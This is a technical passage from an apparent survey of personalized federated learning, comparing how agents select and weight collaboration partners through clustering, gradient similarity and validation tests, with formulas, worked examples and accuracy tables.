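An agent that knows nothing about the others can sometimes do better than pooling everyone's data. Suppose one agent has 100 labels, 90 of them right, and a thousand others each have 100 labels set by coin flips. In the pooled data, the good agent's surplus of 80 right labels is lost in random fluctuations of about 300. Hanneke and Xu give a better method, which lists the classifiers that each agent's data cannot rule out and picks one that is on every list. In this example, the good agent's data rule out the wrong classifier and the coin flips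 rule out nothing, so the method picks the right one.

These impossibility results are compatible with the positive result for clusters. The clustering method's logarithmic factors include a requirement that the number of samples grow with the logarithm of the number of agents. Otherwise, an agent from another cluster could look like a partner by chance. The impossibility proofs rely on so many agents that this requirement is not met.

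When all agents share the same best classifier, pooling is nearly optimal if $\beta=1$ or if the number of agents grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of $n$. Pooling also improves with the number of agents if at least a fixed fraction of them are good. These positive results do not extend to agents whose best classifiers differ, but the impossibility results do, because a method that handles differing classifiers must also handle identical ones.

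Hanneke and Xu leave open the case between a few agents and exponentially many. They ask whether there is a threshold, perhaps some power of $n$, up to which agents can find their partners from data alone. Many real federations fall in this range, with hundreds of agents and hundreds or thousands of examples each.

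## Can an agent choose partners by how similar they are?

Many methods have agents use data to find their partners, though this isn't guaranteed to work, and most look for similarity. Agents can't share their data, so they compare things that training already produces, such as losses, gradients or model parameters. The simplest methods sort agents into groups, while more fine-grained ones give each pair of agents its own weight.

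### Sorting agents into clusters

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, assume that the agents fall into $M$ clusters, that the members of a cluster share a data distribution, and that nobody knows who belongs where. Their algorithm, IFCA, keeps one model per cluster and repeats this round:

1. The server sends all $M$ cluster models to a random subset of agents.
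2. Each of these agents computes the loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. It takes several gradient steps from that model and returns the result, together with the number of the cluster it picked.
4. The server averages the returned models within each cluster.

As the cluster models improve, the agents' choices become more reliable, which improves the models further. For this to work, the cluster models must start in roughly the right places. The proof for linear regression requires the distance between each starting model and its own cluster's best model to be less than a quarter of the smallest distance between any two clusters' best models.

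Given such a start and strongly convex losses, $N$ agents with $n$ samples each get within about $1/\sqrt{Nn}+1/n$ of their cluster's best model, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming a fixed number of clusters. The first term is the error they would have if they knew the clusters, and the second is the error added by sometimes picking the wrong one. With 100 agents and 100 samples each, both terms are 0.01, while an agent training alone would have an error of 0.1.

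IFCA can fail to separate agents if its cluster models are poorly initialized. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents, whose losses are $(x+0.5)^2$ and $(x-0.5)^2$, and two cluster models that start at $-1.5$ and $0$. Both agents have a lower loss at $0$, so both pick that model. Their gradients there are $+1$ and $-1$, which average to zero, so the model never changes and the agents stay in the same cluster. In their simulations, Ghosh and colleagues handled this by running IFCA from ten random starts and counting a trial as a success if any of them came close to the true models.

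Another experiment tested IFCA on images of handwritten digits, rotated four ways to create clusters. With 4,800 agents holding 50 images each, IFCA reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a single global model and 63.3% for local training. With 1,200 agents holding 200 images each, local training rose to 80.1% and IFCA to 95.3%, so IFCA improved more on local training when agents had less data.

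IFCA also requires the number of clusters, $M$, as an input. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) ran it with $M = 2$ on synthetic data that had five clusters, and it did much worse than a method that doesn't need $M$. In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), the server groups the agents using a matrix of their similarities, then starts IFCA with one model per group.

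Real agents may not form clusters. Ghosh and colleagues note that on FEMNIST, where each agent is a person with their own handwriting, several other methods beat a close relative of IFCA. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives another example. Four agents predicted engine wear with a shared encoder and private heads, and a clustering method could split them by how similar their updates were. After a three-round warm-up, it put all four in one cluster in every run. Its error, 15.15, was no better than the 15.02 of FedRep, which doesn't use clusters. The private heads had already captured the differences between the engines' faults.

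### Clustering gradients and resisting attacks

Werner and colleagues compare gradients instead of losses. In their method, Federated-Clustering, every agent sends its model to all the others, and each returns its gradient at that model. The agent then looks for gradients close to its own. It takes its own gradient as the initial centre and replaces every gradient outside a certain radius of the centre with the centre itself. It averages the resulting list to get a new centre, and repeats these steps several times.

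Suppose an agent's own gradient is 1.0, the radius is 2, and the agent receives 1.2, 1.4, 9 and 1,000, the last from an attacker. In the first pass, 9 and 1,000 both count as 1.0, so the new centre is 1.12. Further passes bring it to 1.2, the average of the three close gradients. The attacker does more damage by sending 3, just inside the radius, but that moves the centre only to 1.65.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradients, $\Delta$ the distance between the average gradients of different clusters, $n_i$ the size of agent $i$'s cluster and $\beta$ the fraction of attackers. Werner and colleagues proved that the squared error of the centre is at most of the order of

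$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}+\beta\sigma\Delta.$$

If an agent knew its cluster, the bound would have only the first term. The second term is the error added by having to find the cluster, and it doesn't shrink as the cluster grows. With $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=20$ it is 0.05, so under this bound even a huge cluster helps only about as much as 20 known members would. They also proved that no method can reduce this added error below the order of $\sigma^4/\Delta^2$. That is 0.0025 here, well below 0.05, so a better method may exist. The guarantee holds only if the clusters are far apart, with $\Delta$ at least of the order of $\sigma N/n_i$.

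Agents in the same cluster must have the same optimum, but their data can differ. All their gradients are zero at that optimum, so the bias disappears as training converges, and agent $i$ gets a linear speedup in $n_i$ until the second term dominates.

The tests used images of handwritten digits and 300 agents in four clusters. In one task, each cluster saw the digits at a different rotation, and in the other, each cluster had its own labels for the same images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

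| Method | Rotated digits | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| IFCA | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Ditto | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Local training | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Federated-Clustering | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Training with known clusters | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Federated-Clustering was the only method without outside knowledge that beat local training, but only by 4.1 and 1.8 points, and knowing the clusters added another 8 or 9 points. To save computation, each agent compared itself at every step with a random subgroup of about 19 agents, only about five of them from its own cluster, which may explain part of the gap. Ditto could have scored higher, but Werner and colleagues fixed its penalty after finding that tuning turned it into local training. IFCA scored 17 points below local training on rotated digits here, but at least 15 points above it in Ghosh and colleagues' own test. IFCA depends on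 its starting point, so its results may well vary this much between set-ups.

In another test, half of the participants were attackers, who sent either huge gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. Federated-Clustering still reached high accuracy, while FedAvg's accuracy dropped sharply.

### A weight for every pair of agents

Agents whose differences are gradual have no natural clusters, so it makes sense to let each of them use close agents more and distant ones less. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Cross-Silo Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, did this by comparing the agents' models. In their method, FedAMP, the server keeps a separate mixture $u_i$ for each agent, in which agent $j$'s model has the weight

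$$W_{ij}=c\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/s}.$$

Here $c$ is the largest weight another agent can have, and $s$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Agent $i$'s own model gets the remaining weight. The agent then trains with Ditto's penalty, centred on $u_i$ instead of the global model.

If $c=0.3$, $s=4$ and three agents have one-parameter models of 0, 1 and 10, the first two give each other a weight of 0.23 and give the third almost none. After mixing, the first two models are 0.23 and 0.77, so the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.53. In the next round their weight rises to 0.28 unless local training moves them apart. Huang and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop and see it as the method's strength, because it groups similar agents without predefined groups.

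FedAMP did poorly in a later comparison in *FedAGHN* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Each of 20 agents had five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FedAMP reached 77.3% accuracy, the same as local training, while FedAvg with fine-tuning reached 83.5%. The settings may explain this result. The comparison capped the weight on any other agent at 0.01, so an agent's own model made up at least 81% of its mixture, and it also used a weak penalty.

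### Similarity relative to the remaining error

FedAMP's weights depend on the distance between two agents' models. They don't depend on how far an agent's model is from its optimum, even though the best weight on a biased helper shrinks as training progresses. Philippenko and colleagues account for this in their weights for the all-for-one setting.

They start by asking how much one step can lower agent $i$'s loss. Let $x$ be its current model. The expected excess loss $F_t$ and the symbols $\eta$, $L$ and $\sigma_k^2$ have the same meaning as in weighted gradient averaging. Because the gradient can't change faster than $L$, the loss falls by at least $\eta$ times the inner product of the agent's true gradient with the mixed gradient, minus a term of order $\eta^2$. The inner product of two vectors can be rewritten using their lengths and the distance between them, and for a small enough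 step this leads to the *descent lemma*:

$$F_t-F_{t-1}\le\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_k W_{ik}\Big(\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2-\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\Big)+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\sum_k W_{ik}^2\sigma_k^2.$$

Each agent $k$ has its own term in the first sum. If the distance between the two gradients is smaller than the length of agent $i$'s gradient, the term is negative and agent $k$ helps. Otherwise agent $i$ should ignore it. The *similarity ratio* measures by how much an agent passes this test:

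$$r_{ik}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2}\right).$$

The ratio $r_{ik}$ is 1 when agents $i$ and $k$ have identical gradients, so $r_{ii}$ is always 1. Because the denominator is agent $i$'s gradient, $r_{ik}$ and $r_{ki}$ can differ.

The weights are

$$W_{ik}=\phi(r_{ik})\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2}{\sigma_k^2},\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2}=\sum_k\frac{r_{ik}\,\phi(r_{ik})}{\sigma_k^2},$$

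so noisier agents count for less. Philippenko and colleagues propose two choices of $\phi$. The *continuous* weights use $\phi(r)=r$. The *binary* weights use $\phi(r)=\tau$ if $r\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise, where the agent chooses the threshold $\tau$ in advance. The weights can add up to more than 1, which makes up for the fact that the helpers' gradients fit agent $i$ only partly. With either choice the descent lemma becomes

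$$F_t-F_{t-1}\le-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2.$$

This is the bound for an agent training alone, with $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2$ in place of the agent's own variance. It no longer has the constant bias term that comes from fixed weights.

Suppose agent A has the loss $x^2$, agent B has the loss $(x-1)^2$, and their gradients are equally noisy. A starts at 10 and uses the continuous weights.

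| A's model | A's gradient | B's gradient | Similarity ratio | Weight on B | Variance, compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first, B is almost as useful to A as a copy of A would be. Once A passes B's optimum at 1, B's gradient points the wrong way for A, so A continues alone.

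In a large federation, too, an agent should work with many others early on and with fewer as its error falls. Among the 100 clinics spaced one percentage point apart, the middle clinic has positive ratios with all clinics less than 20 points away while its estimate is 20 points off. When the estimate is 2 points off, only its two nearest neighbours are left. Up to ties, Even and colleagues' lower bound allows the same partners at the same error, but their filter requires knowing the differences between agents and the target error beforehand, whereas the ratio adjusts during training. Philippenko and colleagues proved that the binary weights match the lower bound up to constants for strongly convex losses, if all agents are equally noisy and their gradients differ by a bounded amount. The continuous weights minimise the descent lemma's bound and need no threshold, but they have no such guarantee,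 because helpers with ratios near zero contribute very little.

In practice, an agent has to estimate the ratio from stochastic gradients. Philippenko and colleagues average $m$ of them from each agent and put the averages into the formula. If agent $k$ has exactly the same objective as agent $i$, the estimated squared distance between their gradients is about $2\sigma^2/m$ instead of zero, and the estimated denominator is about $\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2+\sigma^2/m$. Once the squared gradient norm falls below $\sigma^2/m$, agent $i$ therefore tends to reject agent $k$, even though their objectives are identical. This happens close to the optimum, where noise is the agent's main problem and it needs partners most.

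One of their simulations seems to show this effect. It had 20 agents in two clusters, and agents in the same cluster shared an optimum, so they should have collaborated to the end. With ten parameters and a single sample per estimate, the method improved quickly at first and then slowed to the pace of local training, although it kept its early lead. A version that was given the clusters did better.

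On real data the results were mixed. The clearest gain came on CIFAR-10, where half of the 20 agents held five of the classes and half held the other five. The binary weights reached 64.2% test accuracy and the continuous ones 63.5%, compared with 59.0% for local training, 58.5% for Ditto and 30.8% for FedAvg. Local training had higher training accuracy (75.2% against about 70%), so collaboration helped by reducing overfitting. On handwritten digits, a heart disease dataset with four agents and a set of 3D medical scans with three, both versions were within 0.2 points of local training. All methods ran with the same untuned settings, which suited some of them badly. Chayti and colleagues' bias-corrected method scored 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below random guessing, so we can't conclude much about it from this experiment.

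### Do partners really become fewer?

In *Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2024), agents pick partners from a list drawn up before training. As the theory predicts, they used fewer of these partners as training went on, and the collaboration graph hardly changed from about round 60.

FedAGHN, by Song and colleagues, moved in the opposite direction. For each layer, the server compares the directions of the agents' latest updates and gives more weight to agents whose updates are similar. During training, the server also tunes two numbers per layer for each agent. One controls the weight on the agent's own model, and the other controls how strongly the remaining weights differ. Song and colleagues divided 20 agents into five groups of four. They assigned most of the CIFAR-100 data to the groups by class and spread the rest evenly over all agents. The table shows each group's total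 weight in the mixture that an agent receives.

| Source of the mixture | First round | Final round | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| The 3 others in its group | 43% | 22% | 15% |
| The 16 agents in other groups | 54% | 77% | 80% |

By the end, the agents were using almost a plain average. This result probably differs from Philippenko and colleagues' because the two methods use the weights differently. All-for-one uses them in every gradient step, while FedAGHN uses them only to set the model from which each agent starts the next round. Each agent then makes five passes over its own data, which can remove much of the bias. This is close to fine-tuning a global model, and it gave similar accuracy. On eight image tasks, FedAGHN was 3 to 14 points more accurate than local training, but at most 0.8 points more accurate than FedAvg with fine-tuning.

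In the final round, an agent from the same group had nearly twice the weight of one from another group in the deep layers (0.088 versus 0.045), but only slightly more in the shallow layers (0.059 versus 0.051). This supports FedRep's choice to share the lower layers and keep the last one private.

### How collaboration graphs degenerate

*Controlled Collaboration Geometry for Personalized Federated Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses two ways a collaboration graph can stop being useful. The agents may all drift to one shared model or split into separate clusters.

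Agents that collaborate too strongly end up with nearly the same model. Suppose two agents have their optima at 0 and 10. In each round they mix their models, and then local training moves each one 5% of the way back to its own optimum. If each puts a weight of 0.25 on the other's model, they settle at about 4.5 and 5.5, close to the single model that standard federated learning would produce. With a weight of 0.01, they settle at about 1.4 and 8.6.

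The split into clusters comes from updating the weights according to current similarity, as FedAMP does. Suppose three agents have optima at 0, 2 and 4, so the middle agent is equally similar to the other two. A small unrepresentative sample puts its early model at 1.5, while the others are at 0 and 4. Under FedAMP's formula with $s=4$, the middle agent gives the first agent 2.7 times the weight of the third. Mixing then moves its model further from its optimum, to 1.4, and strengthens its tie to the first agent, which caused the move. If this continues, the graph breaks into groups that exchange almost nothing.

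The ICML paper also shows that collaboration can achieve more than clustering with the same number of stored models. If agents' optima are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the server can keep two models, clustering gives every agent either 2.5 or 7.5, leaving some off by 2.5. If the two models are instead 0 and 10, each agent can reach its own optimum by mixing them in the right proportion. In Song and colleagues' experiment with the five groups, FedAGHN also did better than clustering. It reached 51.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.6% for Clustered Federated Learning, an older method that gave no weight to agents outside a group, and 40.3% for local training.

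The remedy in the ICML paper, pFedCCG, measures similarity once and builds a fixed template from it, so errors in the current models can't feed back into the graph. The collaboration weights follow this template, but they are also constrained by how much each agent would contribute to the common model that would result if the agents repeatedly averaged their models without training. pFedCCG sets these shares in advance, which keeps the weights from drifting towards a few dominant agents. It also schedules how strongly the agents collaborate during training. In experiments on images, language, recommendation and the fine-tuning of large language models, it consistently improved personalization and greatly reduced both kinds of collapse.

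But an agent with a fixed template can't correct a mistake in it later or drop partners one by one as its error falls. Which approach is better probably depends on the data. Isolation isn't a problem for an agent that keeps receiving fresh samples, but a graph that stays connected is safer for one that reuses a small dataset.

### The cost of keeping the graph up to date

Methods that compare gradients at the same model need far more communication than the others. The table counts messages when all 100 agents take part.

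| Method | What it compares | Models sent to agents | Models or gradients sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCA, 4 clusters | Losses of the cluster models | 400 per round | 100 |
| Federated-Clustering | Gradients at every agent's model | 9,900 per step | 9,900 |
| Philippenko and colleagues | Gradients at every agent's model | Up to 9,900 per step | Up to 9,900 |
| FedAMP | Model parameters | 100 per round | 100 |
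| FedAGHN | Latest updates, layer by layer | 100 per round | 100 |

A round usually includes many gradient steps, so the real difference is larger. Philippenko and colleagues reduced the work by updating the weights only once every 50 batches in their image experiments. Werner and colleagues offer a less demanding version in which each agent sends the server a running average of its gradients, which takes 100 messages per step in this example. Running averages change slowly, so a mistaken grouping does less damage. The guarantee for this version requires the stronger assumption that agents in the same cluster produce running averages with the same distribution.

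FedAMP and FedAGHN move the work to the server, which has to store every agent's model and compare every pair. For 20 agents and a network of 11 million parameters, FedAGHN computed the weights and mixtures in about one second. With 1,000 agents there would be 499,500 pairs instead of 190. The server also has access to each agent's individual model, whereas IFCA's server needs only an average for each cluster.

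### Similar agents that do not help

A partner can be very similar to an agent without being useful to it. Suppose a hospital has a partner that holds a copy of the same patient records. The two have identical losses and gradients, so every method here would treat the partner as ideal, yet averaging with it removes no noise. Philippenko and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the agents' gradient errors are independent. Hospitals that treat the same patients, or agents that started from the same public dataset, would violate this assumption.

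The similarity ratio can also reject a useful partner. If agent $k$'s loss is three times agent $i$'s, the two share an optimum, but the distance between their gradients is twice the length of agent $i$'s, so the ratio is 0. FedAGHN compares only the gradients' directions and would identify $k$ as a useful partner, but it doesn't detect when a gradient is much too large or so small that it is mostly noise. Comparing model parameters can also mislead, since reordering a neural network's neurons changes its parameters without changing its predictions.

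Philippenko and colleagues answer much of the objection. They compare gradients at the model that agent $i$ is currently training, so agents with different data can still be partners. They also account for how much error is left and, like *SP-CACW*, how noisy each helper is. But they apply the descent lemma to each helper separately, so their rule may reject two helpers whose biases could cancel each other out, like those of the clinics on either side of the middle one.

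IFCA is the only method here in which agents test models on their own data before choosing one. However, each agent chooses among only $M$ models, and in practice it tests them on the same data it trains on.

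## Can an agent measure directly who helps it?

An agent can try out what a partner sends and check whether its own loss falls. This is more direct than comparing gradients or models, which only shows who resembles the agent, since a partner can resemble it closely and still be of no use.

The agent should run this test on data that it did not train on. A clinic's average over nine patients fits those nine better than any other number does, including another clinic's average over a thousand patients. The usual solution is a *validation set*, a part of the data that the agent uses only for tests.

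### Trying out other agents' models

FedFomo, a method from Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*, scores whole models. In each round, agent $i$ receives models $x_j$ that other agents have just trained. It compares them with $x_i$, the model with which it began the round, using its validation loss $L_i$:

$$s_{ij}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{L_i(x_i)-L_i(x_j)}{\|x_j-x_i\|}\right).$$

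The score is the fall in loss per unit of distance between the two models. The agent scales the scores to add up to 1, which gives the collaboration weights $W_{ij}$, and then moves to $x_i+\sum_jW_{ij}(x_j-x_i)$.

Suppose the agent's validation loss is $x^2$, its current model is 4, and it receives the models 2, −3 and 5. The scores are $12/2=6$, $7/7=1$ and 0, because the model 5 has a higher loss than the agent's own. The weights are 6/7, 1/7 and 0, and the new model is about 1.3. Its loss is about 1.7, lower than that of any model the agent received.

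The agents need no prior knowledge of each other's data. Zhang, Sapra and colleagues also let each agent choose the distribution it wants to do well on, so the validation set doesn't have to resemble the training data. A hospital about to open a children's ward could validate on the few children's scans it has, and the weights would then favour partners whose models do well on them.

FedeRiCo, from Sui, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Find Your Friends*, turns the same kind of test into a probability. It treats agent $i$'s data as if one of the agents' models had generated them, without saying which. The weight $W_{ij}$ is the probability that it was model $j$. In each round the agent updates the weights by

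$$W_{ij}\;\propto\;W_{ij}^{\text{old}}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{s}\ell\big(x_j,\xi_s^{(i)}\big)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over agent $i$'s own examples. Agent $i$ also sends gradients back to improve the models it uses, in proportion to these weights. To make a prediction, it averages the outputs of the models rather than their parameters, so it has to store every model that has an appreciable weight.

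The formula quickly concentrates weight on one model. With 100 examples, a model whose average loss is 0.50 gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of one whose average loss is 0.55, and each further round multiplies the ratio again. A model that is slightly ahead at the start can therefore take nearly all the weight, even if others are better. Sui and colleagues replaced the accumulated loss with a moving average that forgets old rounds, and the agents then spread their weight over more partners. To save communication, each agent tests only three others per round. It usually picks those with the highest weights, but 30% of the time it picks at random so that it can discover new partners.

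In their main experiments, Sui and colleagues divided the classes of a dataset into groups and gave each agent data from one group. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, when there were four groups. Office-Home is a dataset of pictures of everyday objects.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 69.0 | 31.1 | 88.1 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 45.7 | 36.2 | 84.5 |
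| FedFomo | 71.1 | 24.5 | 87.9 |
| FedeRiCo | 78.2 | 41.4 | 93.8 |

FedeRiCo was the only method that beat local training on every dataset. FedFomo fell 6.5 points behind local training on CIFAR-100, perhaps partly because it held out 20% of the training data for its tests, a large loss when each class has few pictures. The comparison with FedAvg is less reliable. Without fine-tuning, FedAvg reached 14% on CIFAR-10, close to random guessing, so the shared training settings probably suited it badly. FedeRiCo's test also has a weakness, because it scores models on the agent's training data.

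### Trying out one gradient step

In *Your Data, My Model*, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues test gradients instead of finished models. Agent 1 sends its current model $x$ to a random selection of other agents, and each returns its gradient at that model. For each gradient, agent 1 works out where the step would take it and computes the *reward*, the fall in its own loss:

$$r_j=L_1(x)-L_1\big(x-\eta\nabla L_j(x)\big).$$

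It then takes the step with the largest reward and starts again with a new random selection.

To second order, the reward equals $\eta\langle\nabla L_1,\nabla L_j\rangle-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla L_j^\top H\,\nabla L_j$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_1$. The first term is large when agent $j$'s gradient points the same way as agent 1's, and the second penalises steps that are too long. Agent 1 can therefore use the reward to recognise a partner whose loss is a scaled copy of its own, even though the similarity ratio may rule that partner out. Suppose agent 1's loss is $x^2$ and agent $j$'s is $3x^2$. Starting from $x=1$ with a step size of 0.1, agent $j$'s step leads to 0.4 and gives a reward of 0.84, while a step along agent 1's own gradient gives only 0.36. With a step size of 0.5, agent $j$'s step overshoots to −2 and the reward is −3, so agent 1 turns it down.

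Agent 1 uses all its data as a validation set to choose among the other agents' gradients. The data contribute no gradient of their own, though agent 1 can use them to find a starting point. This suits an agent with too few examples to train on. The main test had 100 agents in two clusters, and each agent had ten examples and needed a linear model with 20 parameters. By testing 20 candidates per step, agent 1 did about as well as a version that always drew a partner from the right cluster.

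Ten examples cannot determine 20 parameters, because infinitely many models fit them perfectly. The method worked here because the other agents supplied the directions and agent 1 only had to tell two well-separated clusters apart. All the experiments used synthetic data of this kind. On real data, a partner that merely holds a copy of agent 1's records would also score well on the test, unless agent 1 measured its loss on data the partner had never seen.

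The same idea works for models without gradients, such as decision trees. Agent 1 labels 100 unlabelled points with its current tree. Each candidate trains a new tree on its own data plus these points, which keep the new tree from differing too much from the current one. Agent 1 then adopts whichever tree does best on its own data. In the tests, this tree generally did better than, or about as well as, a locally trained one.

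### Weighing each partner's bias against its noise

A trial step shows whether a gradient helped this time, but it doesn't separate a partner's lasting bias from the noise of one batch, and the best weight depends on both. *SP-CACW*, which Kiselman and Levy published in June 2026, estimates bias and noise separately. In its all-for-one setting, agent 0 steps along $\sum_ia_ig_i$, where $g_i$ is agent $i$'s stochastic gradient at agent 0's model and the weights $a_i\ge0$ add up to 1.

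Let $b_i=\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_0(x)$ be agent $i$'s bias. With $L$ as in the descent lemma, one step with step size $\eta$ changes agent 0's loss by at most

$$-\frac\eta2\|\nabla f_0(x)\|^2+\frac\eta2\,J(a),\qquad J(a)=\Big\|\sum_ia_ib_i\Big\|^2+\eta L\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_ia_ig_i\Big\|^2.$$

$J$ is the only part that depends on the weights, so agent 0 should make it small. Its first part is the squared bias of the mixture, and its second contains the variance $\sum_ia_i^2\sigma_i^2$ multiplied by $\eta L$. The step size $\eta$ is small in long training, so a unit of squared bias increases $J$ much more than a unit of variance does.

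To get an explicit formula for the weights, Kiselman and Levy replace the squared bias of the mixture with the larger quantity $\sum_ia_i\|b_i\|^2$ and assume that the biases stay fixed. The weights that minimise the resulting bound are

$$a_i=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\lambda-C_1\|b_i\|^2\big)}{2C_2\,\sigma_i^2},\qquad C_1=1+2\eta L,\quad C_2=\eta L,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. A partner whose squared bias exceeds $\lambda/C_1$ gets no weight at all. Among the rest, weight falls in proportion to variance.

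A partner with a slightly different objective can help an agent more than one with the same objective. Suppose agent 0's own gradients have variance 1. Partner P has the same objective as agent 0, but its gradients have variance 4. Partner Q's gradients have a squared bias of 0.01 but a variance of only 0.25.

| $\eta L$ | Weight on own gradient | Weight on P (same objective, noisy) | Weight on Q (slightly biased, precise) | Variance of the mixture |
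|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

With large steps, Q gets twelve times the weight of P. As the steps shrink, noise does less harm and Q's bias matters more, until agent 0 drops Q entirely. A rule based on similarity alone would prefer P in every row.

Agent 0 doesn't know the biases, so it estimates them as training goes on. After each step it takes the difference between agent $i$'s gradient and its own, and updates a running average:

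$$\hat b_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\hat b_i+\beta\,(g_i-g_0).$$

If $\beta=1/t$ at step $t$, the estimate is the plain average of all differences so far. When the true bias is constant, the estimate's squared error is at most $(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_0^2)/t$. Real biases change as the model moves, so Kiselman and Levy kept $\beta$ constant in their experiments to give recent steps more influence. But a constant $\beta$ always leaves some noise in the estimate. With $\beta=0.1$, about 5% of the combined variance of the two gradients remains, so even an exact copy of agent 0 looks slightly biased.

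The algorithm then looks for the weights that would have given the lowest total cost over all the steps so far, and uses them in the next step. Kiselman and Levy prove that its total cost is at most four times that of the best fixed weights, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof again assumes constant biases. Fixed weights are also a weak benchmark, because an agent should drop partners as its remaining error falls. The algorithm does have one advantage over its own formula, which is that it minimises the squared bias of the whole mixture and so can keep two partners whose biases point in opposite directions and cancel.

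In a federation with two distant clusters, SP-CACW has a better guarantee than Federated-Clustering, which sorts gradients by distance in every round. Suppose agent 0 has 100 agents in its cluster, and the clusters are 20 standard deviations apart. Relative to the bound for local training, the main error term is 0.10 for SP-CACW and 0.24 for Federated-Clustering. SP-CACW's term is smaller because its running averages combine evidence about each partner from many steps. SP-CACW's bound also has a term that is proportional to the number of agents and shrinks only as $\log T/T$, so the advantage appears late in training.

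The experiments covered six settings. Two used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one, each of 89 agents saw digits rotated four degrees further than the last agent's. In the other, seven agents in three clusters used different labels for the same digits. On CIFAR-100, 20 agents formed four clusters with 25 classes each, and added noise made the class mixes less clean. On Shakespeare's plays, agents predicted the next character in the text, and each held the lines of seven roles (15 agents) or three (30 agents). The table gives accuracy in percent. FedDisco weights partners by comparing the mix of classes in their data.

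| Method | MNIST, rotated | MNIST, relabelled | CIFAR-100, little noise | CIFAR-100, much noise | Shakespeare, 15 agents | Shakespeare, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 85.2 | 92.4 | 27.4 | 37.0 | 47.2 | 43.7 |
| Ditto | 82.0 | 90.4 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 51.3 | 44.1 |
| FedAMP | 80.8 | 91.2 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 48.6 | 43.6 |
| Federated-Clustering | 84.2 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 53.4 | 48.7 |
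| FedDisco | 54.4 | 35.1 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| SP-CACW | 89.4 | 94.9 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

SP-CACW was the only method that beat local training everywhere, by 2.5 to 24 points. FedDisco was slightly better on CIFAR-100, where agents differ in their mix of classes. It failed on MNIST, probably because rotating or relabelling digits changes what an agent needs without making its mix of classes more informative.

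For reference, Kiselman and Levy also trained a model on the combined data of agent 0's true cluster. It reached 95.3% on the relabelled digits, just above SP-CACW, but only 34.9% on CIFAR-100 with a lot of noise, less than local training. The clusters they built into the data were evidently not the best groups of partners, since agents from other clusters could also help with learning to recognise images. All these figures are the highest average accuracy that each method reached during training, so they somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in use, where nobody can choose the stopping point from test results.

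### Scoring groups of partners

Scoring each partner separately can mislead when one partner's value depends on the others. Kharrat, Canini and Horvath (2025) tested this in *DPFL* with three agents and pictures from CIFAR-10. Agent 1 had only 50 pictures each of aeroplanes, deer, frogs and ships. Agent 2 had plenty of aeroplanes and frogs as well as cars and cats, and agent 3 had plenty of deer and ships as well as dogs and horses. Collaborating with either partner alone lowered agent 1's accuracy by about 11% compared with local training, while collaborating with both raised it by about 6%. Presumably each partner alone pulled the model towards the two classes it shared with agent 1 at the expense of the other two, and the partners together covered all four.

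Conversely, two partners can each be useful alone but redundant or even harmful together. In the table, every agent has a one-parameter model, agent 1's loss is $x^2$, and agents collaborate by taking the plain average of their models.

| Agent 1's model | Partners' models | Loss alone | Loss with one partner | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and −5 | 1 | 9 or 4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −3 and −3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

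In the first row, an agent that scores partners one at a time would reject both and miss the best result. In the second row, it would accept both and do worse than with either one alone.

Checking every possible group is out of the question, since ten candidates already form 1,024 groups. Kharrat and colleagues use a greedy search that goes through the candidates once, in random order. It keeps two groups, one that starts with agent 1 alone and one that starts with agent 1 and all the candidates. For each candidate $j$, agent 1 computes two numbers on its validation set:

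- $u$, the fall in loss from adding $j$ to the small group, or 0 if the loss rises;
- $v$, the fall in loss from removing $j$ from the large group, or 0 if the loss rises.

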